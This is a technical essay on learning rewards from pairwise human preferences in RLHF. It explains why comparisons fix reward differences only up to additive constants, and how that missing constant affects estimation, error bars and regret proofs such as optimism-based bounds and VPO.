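# Learning rewards from pairwise preferences: the missing constant and the case for analysing comparisons instead

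## What comparisons reveal about a hidden reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Developers use it when people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. In the most common form, people compare two answers to the same question, or two recordings of a robot attempting the same task, and pick the better one. Developers then fit a statistical model that gives each option a number, called its reward, so that the options people picked tend to have higher rewards. Finally, an optimisation algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour gets a high reward.

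People supply only comparisons, so the reward itself is never observed. Under the usual models, the probability of each outcome depends on the difference between the two rewards, not on their absolute values. Adding the same number to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged, so even unlimited comparisons can't determine the additive constant. Some theorists keep the reward and work around the constant, while others argue that the analysis should drop rewards and treat the comparison probabilities as the target of learning. Which approach is right depends first on exactly what comparisons determine.

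### From comparisons to a policy

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn by acting. Such a system starts in a state, takes an action and moves to a new state. The sequence of states and actions in one episode is a trajectory, written τ, and R(τ) is its reward. A policy, written π, is the rule, possibly random, by which the system chooses its actions. The value of a policy is the average reward of the trajectories it produces. For a chatbot, an episode is a single step in which the prompt is the state and the complete answer is the action. The policy is the language model's probability distribution over answers to each prompt.

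Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard pipeline for language models. The developers first train a model, which has already learned from a large body of text, to imitate answers that people wrote. Then they collect comparisons. One pair in PRISM, a public dataset, concerns the question who the president of South Africa is. One model answered Jacob Zuma; another answered Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred the second. From many such pairs the developers fit a reward model, usually the language model itself with its output layer removed and a new layer in its place that returns a single number. Finally they train the policy to maximise

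average reward − β × (divergence from the reference policy).

The reference policy is normally the model from the first stage. The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, the policy can drift towards odd answers that score highly because of errors in the fitted reward.

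Raters are asked to compare answers rather than give the reward directly because a rater may have no idea whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 and still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate or safer (Zhao, 2026, *From Approximation to Emergence*).

Much of the theory concerns a learner that puts forward one policy after another as comparisons come in. The usual yardstick is regret, the total shortfall of those policies against the best one. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) defines it over T rounds as

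Regret(T) = Σₜ [J(π*) − J(πₜ)],

where J is the value of a policy under the learner's objective, π* is the best policy and πₜ is the policy of round t. When J comes from the reward, this is regret in reward. One can also count a shortfall in win probability, the chance that an answer drawn from one policy beats an answer drawn from another.

### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from choices back to rewards one needs an assumption about how the choices arise. The usual assumption is that the probability of preferring τ to τ' depends only on the difference between their rewards, through an increasing function σ, the link function:

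P(τ over τ') = σ(R(τ) − R(τ')).

Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, use such an idealised annotator, a "comparison oracle" that picks one of two trajectories at random with the stated probability. They require σ(0) = ½, so that two trajectories with equal rewards are equally likely to be picked. In the Bradley–Terry model, σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.

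Suppose three answers A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0. A beats B with probability σ(1) = 0.731, B beats C with the same probability, and A beats C with probability σ(2) = 0.881. If the rewards were instead 102, 101 and 100, the differences would still be 1, 1 and 2, so the probabilities would be the same. Even a million comparisons from an annotator could not show which set of rewards was the true one.

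The standard way to fit the model is maximum likelihood, which chooses the reward that makes the observed choices most probable. This means maximising the sum of log σ(R(winner) − R(loser)) over all the comparisons. Adding the same constant to every reward leaves this sum unchanged, so fitting the model does not determine the level of the rewards.

The Bradley–Terry model is much older than RLHF. According to *Estimation of partial rankings from sparse, noisy comparisons* (2025), Zermelo introduced it, and Bradley and Terry, whose paper on paired comparisons appeared in 1952, found it independently. Economists derive the same formula from a random-utility model, in which a person adds a momentary random error to the reward of each option and picks the option with the higher total. If the errors are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution (a skewed bell curve used in the statistics of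 extreme values), the difference between two errors follows a logistic distribution, which gives the Bradley–Terry formula. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) gives this derivation as the model's foundation in RLHF. Normally distributed errors would give a different link function. In either case the constant is lost because adding the same bonus to every option changes nobody's choice.

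The derivation describes one person with one set of rewards, but datasets pool comparisons from many people. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the score fitted to pooled comparisons summarises a rule for aggregating people's tastes, rather than a neutral "human preference". That rule follows from who labelled what, the label model and the loss function. Any claim about what comparisons identify therefore assumes that a single reward underlies them.

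### Why only the differences are identifiable

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, however much data that takes. For rewards, we need to prove that adding a constant to every reward leaves the distribution of comparisons unchanged, and that under the right conditions no other change to the rewards does.

The first takes one line. Let R'(τ) = R(τ) + c for every trajectory. Then

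R'(τ) − R'(τ') = R(τ) + c − R(τ') − c = R(τ) − R(τ'),

and σ returns the same probability for the same difference. No property of σ enters the argument, so the shift is invisible under every link.

For the second claim the link must be known and strictly increasing. Unlimited data give the exact probability p(τ, τ') for each pair that people compare. A strictly increasing function never takes the same value twice, so it has an inverse, and

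R(τ) − R(τ') = σ⁻¹(p(τ, τ')).

The inverse of the logistic link is the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). In the example, log(0.731/0.269) = 1 and log(0.881/0.119) = 2, which are the original reward differences. Suppose two rewards R and R' both fit the data perfectly. They have the same difference on every compared pair, so R' − R is the same for both members of the pair. It therefore stays constant along any chain of comparisons, from τ₁ to τ₂, from τ₂ to τ₃ and so on. If such chains connect all the trajectories, R' − R is a single number c, so R' = R + c and the data leave only this constant undetermined.

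Chains of comparisons also save annotators work. If they compare A with B and B with C but never A with C, the two log-odds add up to 2, so the model predicts that people will prefer A to C with probability 0.881. If the actual probability were different, no reward would fit all their choices under this link.

Picking one reward among the many that fit requires an anchor, a convention such as R(C) = 0 or a mean reward of zero. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) notes that an anchor can constrain any fixed weighted sum of the rewards, provided the weights do not add up to zero. If they did, the constraint would restrict only differences between rewards, and one could still add the same constant to every reward. The anchor only sets where zero falls on the scale, as the choice between Celsius and Kelvin does for temperature, and carries no information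 about people.

Adding a constant to every trajectory's reward does not change regret, because the constant raises J(π*) and J(πₜ) by the same amount and cancels in each term of the sum. However, a constant added at every step does not cancel when episodes differ in length. Even a per-trajectory constant can cause problems in the estimators and proofs that lead up to a regret bound, where rewards do not always appear in pairs.

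### One constant for each connected group

The proof required a chain of comparisons connecting any two trajectories. The data form a graph with a dot for each trajectory and a line between any two that people compared. If the graph splits into groups with no lines between them, the argument holds only within each group. Each group then has its own constant, which can change without affecting the others. With n trajectories in k groups, the comparisons determine n − k independent reward differences and leave k constants free.

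The Fisher information matrix gives the same count. It measures how sharply the likelihood curves as the rewards move away from their true values, and a zero eigenvalue marks a direction in which the likelihood does not curve. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states that a connected graph has exactly one such direction, which raises every score equally. Each additional disconnected group adds another.

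In RLHF for language models, comparisons usually form separate groups because annotators compare answers to the same prompt. Suppose A, B and C answer one prompt, and D and E answer another with rewards 1 and 0. Raising the rewards of D and E to 51 and 50 doesn't change the probability of any within-prompt comparison. More generally, Zhao proves that for any function c of the prompt x, the rewards R(x, y) and R(x, y) + c(x) induce the same Bradley–Terry probabilities. Each prompt therefore has at least one free constant, so a dataset with a hundred thousand prompts has at least a hundred thousand of them.

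A score of 3 for one answer and 1 for an answer to a different prompt is therefore no evidence that the first answers its prompt better. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem with a program. Zhao therefore advises evaluating a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to, rather than treating its raw score as a measure of absolute quality.

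How close a dataset comes to forming one connected group depends a good deal on its purpose. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with public "arenas" that rank whole chatbots by pairwise votes. One arena dataset holds more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, with the average model appearing in over 26,000 of them. Only one constant is missing in that case, and any model can serve as the anchor. In reward modelling, a typical answer appears in only one comparison, so N answers give N/2 comparisons. If each answer is treated as a separate item, the graph of such a dataset consists of N/2 isolated pairs, and the data determine the difference within each pair but no differences between pairs.

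### Finite data need wins in both directions

The discussion so far has assumed unlimited data. A finite sample adds another condition, which a connected graph alone does not satisfy.

Suppose annotators compare A with B ten times and B with C ten times. A wins seven of the first ten, and B wins all of the second ten. The comparison graph is connected, but lowering R(C) always makes B's ten wins more probable, so the likelihood has no maximum at any finite value. The general condition depends on a directed graph, which has an arrow from one item to another if somebody preferred the first to the second at least once. Ford proved in 1957 that, given a suitable anchor, a unique finite maximum-likelihood estimate exists exactly when this graph is strongly connected, meaning that every item can be reached from every other by following the arrows. In the example, no arrow leaves C. If one annotator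 preferred C to B even once, the graph would be strongly connected and the estimate would exist.

Collecting more data fixes this problem, although it can't recover the missing constant. Under the logistic link, every comparison probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so if people keep comparing the same pairs, upsets will eventually occur on all of them, and a connected graph will become strongly connected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* gives conditions on the true scores and on how well connected the graph is under which this has very probably already happened.

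But RLHF datasets seldom contain repeated comparisons of the same pair. With one label per pair, one answer has won every comparison it appeared in and the other has lost every one, so an unrestricted fit would drive the difference between their scores to infinity. Kaufmann and colleagues note this danger and attribute the finite, useful differences in actual reward models to the smoothness of neural networks, which forces similar answers to have similar scores. So part of what looks like measured strength of preference comes from the network rather than from the annotators.

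### Rewards built from shared features

That smoothness points to shared features, which the item-by-item picture leaves out. A reward model has to score answers that no annotator has seen, so developers don't fit a separate number for each answer. They make the reward a function of features that all prompts and answers share, and these features can tie separate constants together.

Liu and colleagues work through the linear case. Let φ(x, y) be a list of numbers that describes prompt x and answer y; in LLaMA 7B, an open language model, the list is 4,096 numbers long. The reward is η·φ(x, y), a weighted sum with weights η, and fitting it amounts to logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Two sets of weights η and η' then give identical probabilities exactly when

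(η − η')·[φ(x, y) − φ(x, y')] = 0

for every compared pair. Comparisons identify only those directions of η that change some reward difference. If the feature differences in the data point in enough directions to span the whole feature space, η' must equal η, and there is no free constant left, neither a global one nor one per prompt.

A reward model can rank answers to different prompts even though comparisons within a prompt cannot detect a constant added to all of that prompt's rewards. The ranking depends on the modeller's decision to leave such a constant, c(x), out of the formula. Suppose the formula has one feature, the number of correct facts in an answer. The answers to one prompt contain three facts and one fact, and people prefer the first with probability 0.731. That probability corresponds to log-odds of 1, so each of the two extra facts is worth 0.5, and the rewards are 1.5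 and 0.5. The answers to another prompt contain five and four facts, so the model assigns them 2.5 and 2.0, above both answers to the first prompt, although no annotator compared answers across the two prompts. If the true reward were 0.5 per fact plus a c(x) that varies by prompt, every comparison within a prompt would have come out the same, but the ranking across prompts might be reversed.

Any feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for every answer to that prompt, so comparing those answers cannot determine its weight. A neural network that reads the prompt and answer together can easily represent such a feature. It will still return a definite reward level for each prompt, but where the comparisons do not determine that level, it comes from the starting weights, the architecture and the training procedure.

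A more robust remedy is to collect comparisons across prompts. A comparison between answers in two separate groups merges the groups and removes one constant. In their theory, Sun and colleagues find no inherent advantage in restricting annotators to answers to the same prompt. Their error bounds, for a network that takes embeddings (numerical summaries of prompt and answer) as input, allow pairs from different prompts and concern the true reward up to a single additive constant. The algebra relies on the separate assumption that people can judge a good poem against a good program as reliably as they judge two poems.

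### What the link contributes

Recovering reward differences also requires assuming a formula for the link σ, which the data do not supply. Replacing R with 2R and σ(x) with σ(x/2) leaves every probability unchanged, so the choice of link sets the unit of reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, one unit of reward is one unit of log-odds. In the random-utility interpretation, the unit reflects an assumed spread of the random errors. The unit makes no difference to a policy that only maximises average reward, but it matters when the objective includes the divergence penalty, because doubling all rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β.

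A wrong link can do worse than stretch the scale, since it can also change the spacing of the rewards. Wang and colleagues prove two impossibility results on this point. In the first, the link is unknown but has only two candidates. Three outcomes s₁, s₂ and s₃ have the comparison probabilities

P(s₁ over s₂) = 0.7, P(s₂ over s₃) = 0.8, P(s₁ over s₃) = 0.903.

The logistic link reproduces all three comparison probabilities with rewards of 0.847, 0 and −1.386 for s₁, s₂ and s₃. A piecewise linear link, with slope 1 up to a reward difference of 0.3 and slope 0.516 beyond it, reproduces them with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. The learner must choose between action b, which always leads to s₂, and action a, a gamble between s₁ and s₃. With the probabilities printed in the proof, 0.39 for s₁ and 0.61 for s₃, action b is better under both sets of rewards, so the example fails. Swapping the two probabilities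 fixes it. The gamble then has an expected reward of −0.024 under the logistic rewards and +0.005 under the others, while b gives 0 under both. The lemma still holds, and for any probability of s₁ between 0.600 and about 0.621, knowing the comparison probabilities exactly does not determine which action is best.

That window is narrow because comparison probabilities constrain the reward even when the link is unknown. If the link is strictly increasing, sorting the pairs by comparison probability also sorts them by reward difference. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a classical theorem of Suppes and Winet, which states that the order of the differences determines the reward up to a positive linear transformation if the set of items is rich enough to contain, for instance, approximate midpoints between any two of them. Three outcomes are too few to meet this condition. With a dense set of outcomes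 and exact probabilities for all pairs, the order would determine the spacing of the rewards and hence which gamble is better, leaving only the unit and the zero open. Datasets with one label per pair offer nothing close to this, so for them the choice of link remains a substantive assumption.

In the second result, the link is known but reveals only the order of outcomes, because people always choose the better one, however small its advantage. They prefer s₁ to s₂, s₂ to s₃ and s₁ to s₃, each with probability 1. Rewards of 0.5, 0 and −1 fit these choices, and so do 1, 0 and −0.5. An even gamble between s₁ and s₃ is worth −0.25 in the first case and +0.25 in the second, while s₂ is worth 0 in both, so the best choice is s₂ in the first case and the gamble in the second. Noiseless annotators would thus be less informative than fallible ones, because how often fallible annotators disagree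 shows how far apart two outcomes are.

Sun and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, so any increasing transformation of the true reward will do. The two positions are compatible because they concern different decisions. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several answers, but choosing between a gamble and a sure thing also requires knowing the size of the differences in reward. A policy in an uncertain environment faces such choices constantly. The size of the differences also matters for a language model under the divergence penalty, which has to trade reward against departure from the reference policy.

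The logistic function lies between the flat link of the second result and one that stays steep. It is strictly increasing everywhere, so in principle comparisons can identify every difference in reward, but it flattens quickly. Rewards 10 apart give a preference probability of 0.99995 and rewards 11 apart give 0.99998, so distinguishing the two cases takes a very large number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues therefore assume that the slope of σ stays above some α > 0 over the range of possible differences. Their bound on the number of comparisons grows as 1/α², and they acknowledge that for the logistic link α can shrink exponentially with the length of the task.

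According to *Sign-SZPO* (2025), the loss in performance "could be non-negligible" when people's choices do not follow the assumed link. One response is to learn the policy directly instead of trying to recover the reward. Kallus (2025) does this in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, leaving the link unknown and unrestricted. He allows the quantity behind the choices to remain unidentified and bounds the error of the policy, whereas econometricians would add assumptions until the parameters became identifiable.

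## Where the missing constant breaks estimation and regret proofs

Developers who use fitted rewards only to compare options never need the missing constant. But two standard calculations use the level of a single reward. One puts error bars on the fitted scores, and the other proves that a learner that explores will lose less and less as comparisons come in.

### A direction in which the likelihood is flat

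Take the answers A, B and C with rewards 2, 1 and 0, and suppose annotators compare A with B 100 times and B with C 100 times. If the rewards move away from the best fit in the direction x = (x_A, x_B, x_C), the curvature of the log-likelihood, by a formula in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, is

Σ n_ij · p_ij(1 − p_ij) · (x_i − x_j)².

The sum runs over the pairs that people compared, n_ij is the number of comparisons, and p_ij is the probability that i beats j. Both pairs in the example have p = 0.731, so each contributes its squared gap multiplied by 100 × 0.731 × 0.269 = 19.7. Moving A up by 1 and C down by 1 gives a curvature of 39.3. Moving all three up by 1 gives zero curvature because every gap is zero.

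The rows of the Fisher information matrix are (1, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 1), all multiplied by 19.7. Each row sums to zero, so the direction (1, 1, 1) has eigenvalue zero. The other two eigenvalues are 19.7 and 59. Statisticians normally get the variances of their estimates by inverting this matrix, but a matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse.

The flat direction also appears when developers train a neural reward model. The last layer typically computes η·φ(x, y) + b, a weighted sum of features plus a bias b that is the same for every answer. If the model gives probability p to the annotator's choice, a training step pushes the winner's reward up in proportion to 1 − p and the loser's down by the same amount. For example, if A beats B at rewards 2 and 1, the pushes are +0.269 and −0.269. Both rewards include b, so the pushes on it cancel for every pair, and the comparison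 loss leaves b at its starting value.

Two reward models that start with biases of 0 and 3 will keep those biases, however many comparisons they train on. If a developer uses the disagreement between their raw scores to measure uncertainty, the result partly reflects those starting biases. Each model's average score can still drift during training, because the weights η that separate good answers from bad ones also affect the average.

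Many training procedures also penalise large rewards or weights, which implicitly fixes the constant. Suppose the loss includes a tiny multiple of R(A)² + R(B)² + R(C)². The rewards (2, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1) have the same differences, but their sums of squares are 5 and 2, so the penalty favours the second set. For any given differences, the sum of squares is smallest when the mean reward is zero. A penalty on a network's weights is harder to interpret. It pulls b to zero if it covers b, while the average score depends on η·φ. Liu and colleagues describe two ways to handle this in practice: impose an explicit normalisation, or interpret the model only through the comparisons and rankings it produces.

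### Error bars that depend on the anchor

Once the analyst picks an anchor, every score has a well-defined variance, but that variance depends on the anchor. The variance of an estimated difference between two scores is the same whichever anchor is used. In the example, the estimated difference between A and B has variance 1/19.7 = 0.051, and so does the difference between B and C. The estimated difference between A and C is the sum of these two independent estimates, so its variance is 0.102.

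The variance of A's own score does change. If C's reward is set to zero, A's score is the difference between A and C, with variance 0.102. If the scores must sum to zero, A's score is two thirds of the A–B difference plus one third of the B–C difference, and its variance is (4/9 + 1/9) × 0.051 = 0.028.

| Anchor | Variance of A | Variance of B | Variance of C | Variance of A − B | Variance of A − C |
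|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R(C) = 0 | 0.102 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| R(B) = 0 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Scores sum to zero | 0.028 | 0.011 | 0.028 | 0.051 | 0.102 |

Changing the anchor from C at zero to scores that sum to zero cuts the standard error of A from 0.32 to 0.17 without any new comparisons. Adding the variances of two scores also gives the wrong variance for their difference, because the estimates are correlated. With C at zero, the variances of A and B add up to three times the correct variance of A − B. With the scores summing to zero, the variances of A and C add up to slightly more than half the correct variance of A − C.

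Fixing one item's score at zero can make the other scores look misleadingly uncertain, as a small survey shows. In March 2020, faculty in Carnegie Mellon University's statistics department asked the department about its favourite online activities during the pandemic. The 52 respondents made 750 comparisons among 21 activities. BradleyTerry2, a widely used software package, sets the first item's score to zero. In this survey, the first item was "Virtual Meeting", which appeared in only eight comparisons. Its score therefore had no error bar, while the intervals for all the other activities were so wide that it was hard to call any of them more popular than another. When the analysts instead made the scores sum to zero, "Virtual Meeting" had a wide interval and most of the others became narrow.

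The curvature formula explains the size of the effect. The product p(1 − p) is at most ¼, so eight comparisons add at most 2 to the information about "Virtual Meeting". The variance of its position relative to the other activities is therefore at least 0.5, and the standard error at least 0.71. When that activity is the anchor, every other score has a standard error at least this large.

*Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* proves that the sum-to-zero anchor minimises the total variance of the scores, and recommends it for practical use. In the example with A, B and C, the totals are 0.068 for that anchor and 0.102 and 0.153 for the other two. The recommendation is good advice about presentation, but a table of differences with their standard errors would have been the same whichever anchor was used, and it would have shown the survey's readers what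 they wanted to know, which activities people preferred to which.

### How a proof by optimism works

Error bars matter more to a learner that uses them to decide what to try next. A learner that always plays the policy with the best record may never discover a better one. The classical remedy is optimism, which means choosing the policy with the highest value under any reward function that still fits the data. The policy then either performs as well as predicted or produces data showing that the estimate was too high.

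The standard proof assumes that the learner observes the reward of each trajectory directly, with some noise. After t − 1 episodes it has a least-squares estimate R̂ and a confidence set, which contains every candidate reward R with

Σ_{s<t} (R(τ_s) − R̂(τ_s))² ≤ β.

The analyst chooses β so that the true reward R* very probably belongs to the set. The learner then picks the candidate R̃ and the policy πₜ that together give the highest value. Since R* is one of the candidates, this optimistic value is at least as high as the true value of the best policy. The regret of the episode therefore cannot exceed the gap between what the learner hoped for from πₜ and what πₜ really delivers on average:

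J(π*) − J(πₜ) ≤ average of [R̃(τ) − R*(τ)] over trajectories τ of πₜ.

Both R̃ and R* lie in the confidence set, so the gap at any τ is at most the width of the set there, wₜ(τ), the largest difference between the values that two candidates give to τ. Total regret over all episodes is therefore at most the sum of the widths at the trajectories the learner visits, apart from random fluctuation.

We still need to show that this sum grows slowly. Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension for this purpose in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013). They imagine an opponent, the eluder, who tries to keep showing the learner actions that it understands poorly. A new trajectory is a surprise at scale ε if two candidates differ by more than ε on it even though their squared differences on all earlier trajectories add up to at most ε². The eluder dimension d is, roughly, the length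 of the longest sequence in which every trajectory is a surprise given those before it.

If each episode yields one observation, a lemma in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014) implies that the width can exceed ε in at most (4β/ε² + 1)·d episodes. With β = 10, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 20,005 episodes, even if the learner plays a million. Applying the lemma at every value of ε shows that the sum of the widths over T episodes grows roughly as √(βdT), so the average loss per episode goes to zero.

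The eluder dimension is still a current tool, and *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) uses it to bound sums of squared widths. But *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) points out that it is exponentially large even for a single ReLU neuron, one of the basic units of a neural network. The theory therefore covers rewards close to linear in known features much better than it covers the neural reward models developers train.

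### The width that never shrinks

With comparisons, the confidence set has to contain the rewards whose predicted probabilities fit the observed choices. If R is in this set, so is R + c. Only the range of rewards the analyst allows limits c.

Suppose the true rewards run from 0 to 1 and the analyst allows candidates between −5 and 5. Shifting the true reward down by 5 or up by 4 gives candidates that stay in the confidence set however much data is collected, so the set has a width of at least 9 at every trajectory. After 10,000 episodes the widths add up to at least 90,000. A learner that loses at most 1 per episode cannot have a regret above 10,000. The proof is still correct up to the sum of the widths, but the resulting bound is at least nine times weaker than the obvious one and grows just as fast.

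The proof breaks at the lemma that limits how often the width can be large. The factor 4β in that lemma is an upper bound on the sum of squared reward differences, over past data, between any two candidates in the confidence set. For R and R + 9, this sum grows by 81 per episode and reaches 8,100 after 100 episodes. A simpler class of rewards would not help. The class of constant functions has an eluder dimension of only 1, and a learner that observed rewards would soon estimate the constant accurately, but comparisons give no information about it.

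Tightening the allowed range fixes this only if the analyst knows exactly where the true rewards lie. If candidates can lie between 0 and 1 and the true rewards run from 0.3 to 0.8, the rewards can still be shifted down by as much as 0.3 or up by as much as 0.2, a total range of 0.5. The widths then add up to at least 0.5 per episode, which is also the most the learner can lose in an episode, so the bound is again useless.

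The confidence interval for a difference in rewards narrows with more comparisons, because the constant cancels. For two trajectories with true rewards 1 and 0, the 95% interval for the difference is about 0.88 wide after 100 comparisons and about 0.09 wide after 10,000. The interval for either reward alone is still at least 9 wide.

A reward-based proof can use these shrinking widths if the analyst anchors the reward by setting R(τ₀) = 0 for one trajectory τ₀. The width of R(τ) is then the width of R(τ) − R(τ₀), which shrinks as people compare the two trajectories directly or through a chain. The survey shows why the choice of τ₀ matters. If τ₀ appears in only eight comparisons, the uncertainty about how it compares with other trajectories stays in every width, and the learner has to keep generating τ₀ or use a better anchor.

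### Optimism without an anchor

The missing constant can affect the optimistic learner's choices as well as the proof. With unlimited data the learner would still choose well, since the same shifts are available for every policy, but with finite data the constant can remove the learner's reason to explore.

Suppose the learner can give answer A, B or C. From many comparisons it knows that A is 0.5 better than C. It has never tried B, which could be anywhere from 0 to 1 better than C. One candidate reward function gives C, A and B the values 0, 0.5 and 1, and another gives them 0, 0.5 and 0. With the anchor R(C) = 0, the best answer is worth 1 under the first candidate and 0.5 under the second, so an optimistic learner acts on the first and tries B. Without the anchor, the learner may add 4 to every value in the first candidate and 4.5 to every value in the second. The best answer is then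 worth 5, the top of the allowed range, under both candidates, and optimism no longer favours either. If the learner acts on the second, it plays A. More comparisons of A with C give it no information about B, so it can keep playing A forever, losing 0.5 per episode if B is really 1 better than C.

Mei, Goshvadi and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, had to deal with this problem in a method for language models, which they call VPO. Confidence sets for large neural networks are too hard to compute, so VPO builds optimism into the fitting of the reward. It chooses the reward r that minimises

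ℓ(r) − α·J*(r).

Here ℓ(r) is the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons, J*(r) is the value of the best policy for r (including the divergence penalty), and α sets the strength of the optimism. Among rewards that fit about equally well, the method favours those whose best policy has a high value. When the developers have only a fixed dataset, they reverse the sign of the second term, which makes the method pessimistic.

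Adding c(x) to the reward of every answer to prompt x leaves ℓ unchanged and raises J* by the average of c(x) over prompts. With α = 1, adding 1,000 to all rewards therefore lowers the objective by 1,000. Larger constants lower it without limit, so the objective has no minimum. In the pessimistic version, subtracting a constant has the same effect.

Mei and colleagues remove the ambiguity by allowing only rewards whose average is zero when prompts come from their usual distribution and answers come from a fixed "calibration policy". This condition sets one number, while a dataset with many prompts has many free constants. One number is enough, because J* depends on the constants only through their average. For an arbitrary reward, the condition amounts to replacing J*(r) with

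J*(r) − average reward of the calibration policy,

which is a difference, and any shift cancels in it.

Unlike the anchor in the survey, this one can change what the system learns. The two earlier candidates for A, B and C show this if we leave out the divergence penalty. If the calibration policy always answers C, the bonus is 1 for the candidate in which B is good and 0.5 for the candidate in which B is poor, so the method leans towards trying B. If the calibration policy always answers B, the bonuses become 1 − 1 = 0 and 0.5 − 0 = 0.5, so the method leans towards the candidate in which B is poor.

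The algebra of the full method agrees. Under the divergence penalty, the best policy π_r for a reward r has the property that r(x, y) − β log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the same for every answer y to a given prompt, where π_ref is the reference policy. Its average over prompts is J*(r), whichever distribution the answers come from. If they come from the calibration policy, the reward averages to zero and only the second term remains:

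J*(r) = −β × average of log[π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] under the calibration policy.

Favouring a high J* therefore pushes the learned policy away from the calibration policy, and the pessimistic version pulls it closer. Mei and colleagues consider this effect desirable. In the pessimistic version, setting the calibration policy to the dataset's distribution of preferred answers gives an objective close to that of DPO-Positive, an existing method that guards against making preferred answers less likely during training. They also use other calibration policies to interpret three methods that appeared at about the same time as VPO.

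They prove that, under this condition, the regret of the optimistic version grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors, when rewards are linear in d known features. The bound also depends on the largest ratio between the probability the calibration policy gives to an answer and the probability the reference policy gives to it. This ratio is smallest, at 1, when the two policies are the same. Another factor in the bound is exp(2C + C/β), where C limits the size of the reward's weights. For C = 1 and β = 0.1 this factor is about 163,000, so the bound shows how regret grows but is too large to give a useful figure for a realistic run.

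The zero-average condition loses no generality if rewards can be arbitrary functions, since one can always subtract the average from the true reward. It is restrictive under the linear model, because a reward that is linear in fixed features may stop being linear in them after the subtraction. Centring the features under the calibration policy first would avoid this.

In simulations averaged over 50 runs, VPO with a suitable α had slightly higher regret than plain maximum likelihood in the first 100 rounds but lower total regret in the long run. The simulations always used the reference policy as the calibration policy, so they don't show how much the choice of calibration policy matters.

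### Regret in reward is already a difference

Regret in reward avoids these problems because a constant added to every trajectory's reward cancels, as do constants that differ between prompts. For example, if the prompt with answers D and E makes up half of all prompts, adding 50 to both answers' rewards raises every policy's value by 25, so the difference between the best policy's value and any other's is unchanged. This also holds with the divergence penalty, which doesn't contain the reward. Regret in the theorem of Mei and colleagues is a difference of this kind, so it is the same for every reward that predicts the same comparisons within prompts, although J*(r*) alone is not.

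The constant cancels only if it shifts every policy's value equally, so it may depend only on things the policy doesn't influence. A chatbot does not choose its prompts, so one constant per prompt is harmless. But if people judged short clips of a robot at work and only compared clips that start in the same state, each state would have its own constant, and the robot's behaviour affects which states it reaches. Adding 50 to the reward of every clip from one state would raise the value of a policy that reaches that state in 40% of episodes by 20, and the value of a policy that reaches it in 30% by 15. Regret would then depend on constants that the comparisons don't determine.

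Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-loop*, give the missing constant as one of two reasons why algorithms from ordinary reinforcement learning cannot be applied directly to preferences. Those algorithms estimate the value of a policy, which is impossible if the rewards are known only up to a shift. But regret requires only the difference between the values of two policies that start from the same state, and that difference is identifiable, given a known link and comparisons that connect the trajectories the policies produce. Chen and colleagues respond to the missing constant by placing their confidence sets on the comparison probabilities, as do Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*. The missing constant does not make this necessary, since an algorithm could keep the reward and use only its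 differences.

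## Keeping the reward and working with differences

The most direct way to handle the missing constant is to keep the reward but use only differences between rewards. Regret depends only on these differences, and keeping the reward lets theorists reuse the algorithms and proofs built for ordinary reinforcement learning, in which the system observes its rewards. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than ordinary reinforcement learning, because existing algorithms can, with little or no overhead, handle preferences that come from a reward.

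The added difficulty can be large, and it comes mostly from the slope of the link function rather than the missing constant.

### Converting probabilities into rewards

Comparisons provide estimates of probabilities, so the learner has to invert the link to get reward differences. Let Δ be the true difference between two rewards and Δ' an estimate of it, with p = σ(Δ) and p' = σ(Δ'). By the mean value theorem, p − p' equals Δ − Δ' multiplied by the slope of σ at some point between the two. Let κ, the slope constant, be the largest value of one over the slope across all possible differences. Then

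|Δ − Δ'| ≤ κ · |p − p'|.

The logistic link has slope σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) = 1/(2 + eˣ + e⁻ˣ), which is ¼ when two rewards are equal and shrinks quickly as they move apart. Rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by 2, which gives κ ≈ 9.5. Rewards between −5 and 5 can differ by 10, which gives κ ≈ 22,000. Total rewards in a ten-step task with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step can also differ by 10, so κ is the same. For a twenty-step task, κ is about 485 million.

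Reward differences of 0 and 1 correspond to preference probabilities of 0.5 and 0.731, so near zero a probability error of 0.231 produces an error of 1 in the reward difference. Differences of 9 and 10 correspond to probabilities of 0.99988 and 0.99995, so in that range a probability error of only 0.00008 produces the same error.

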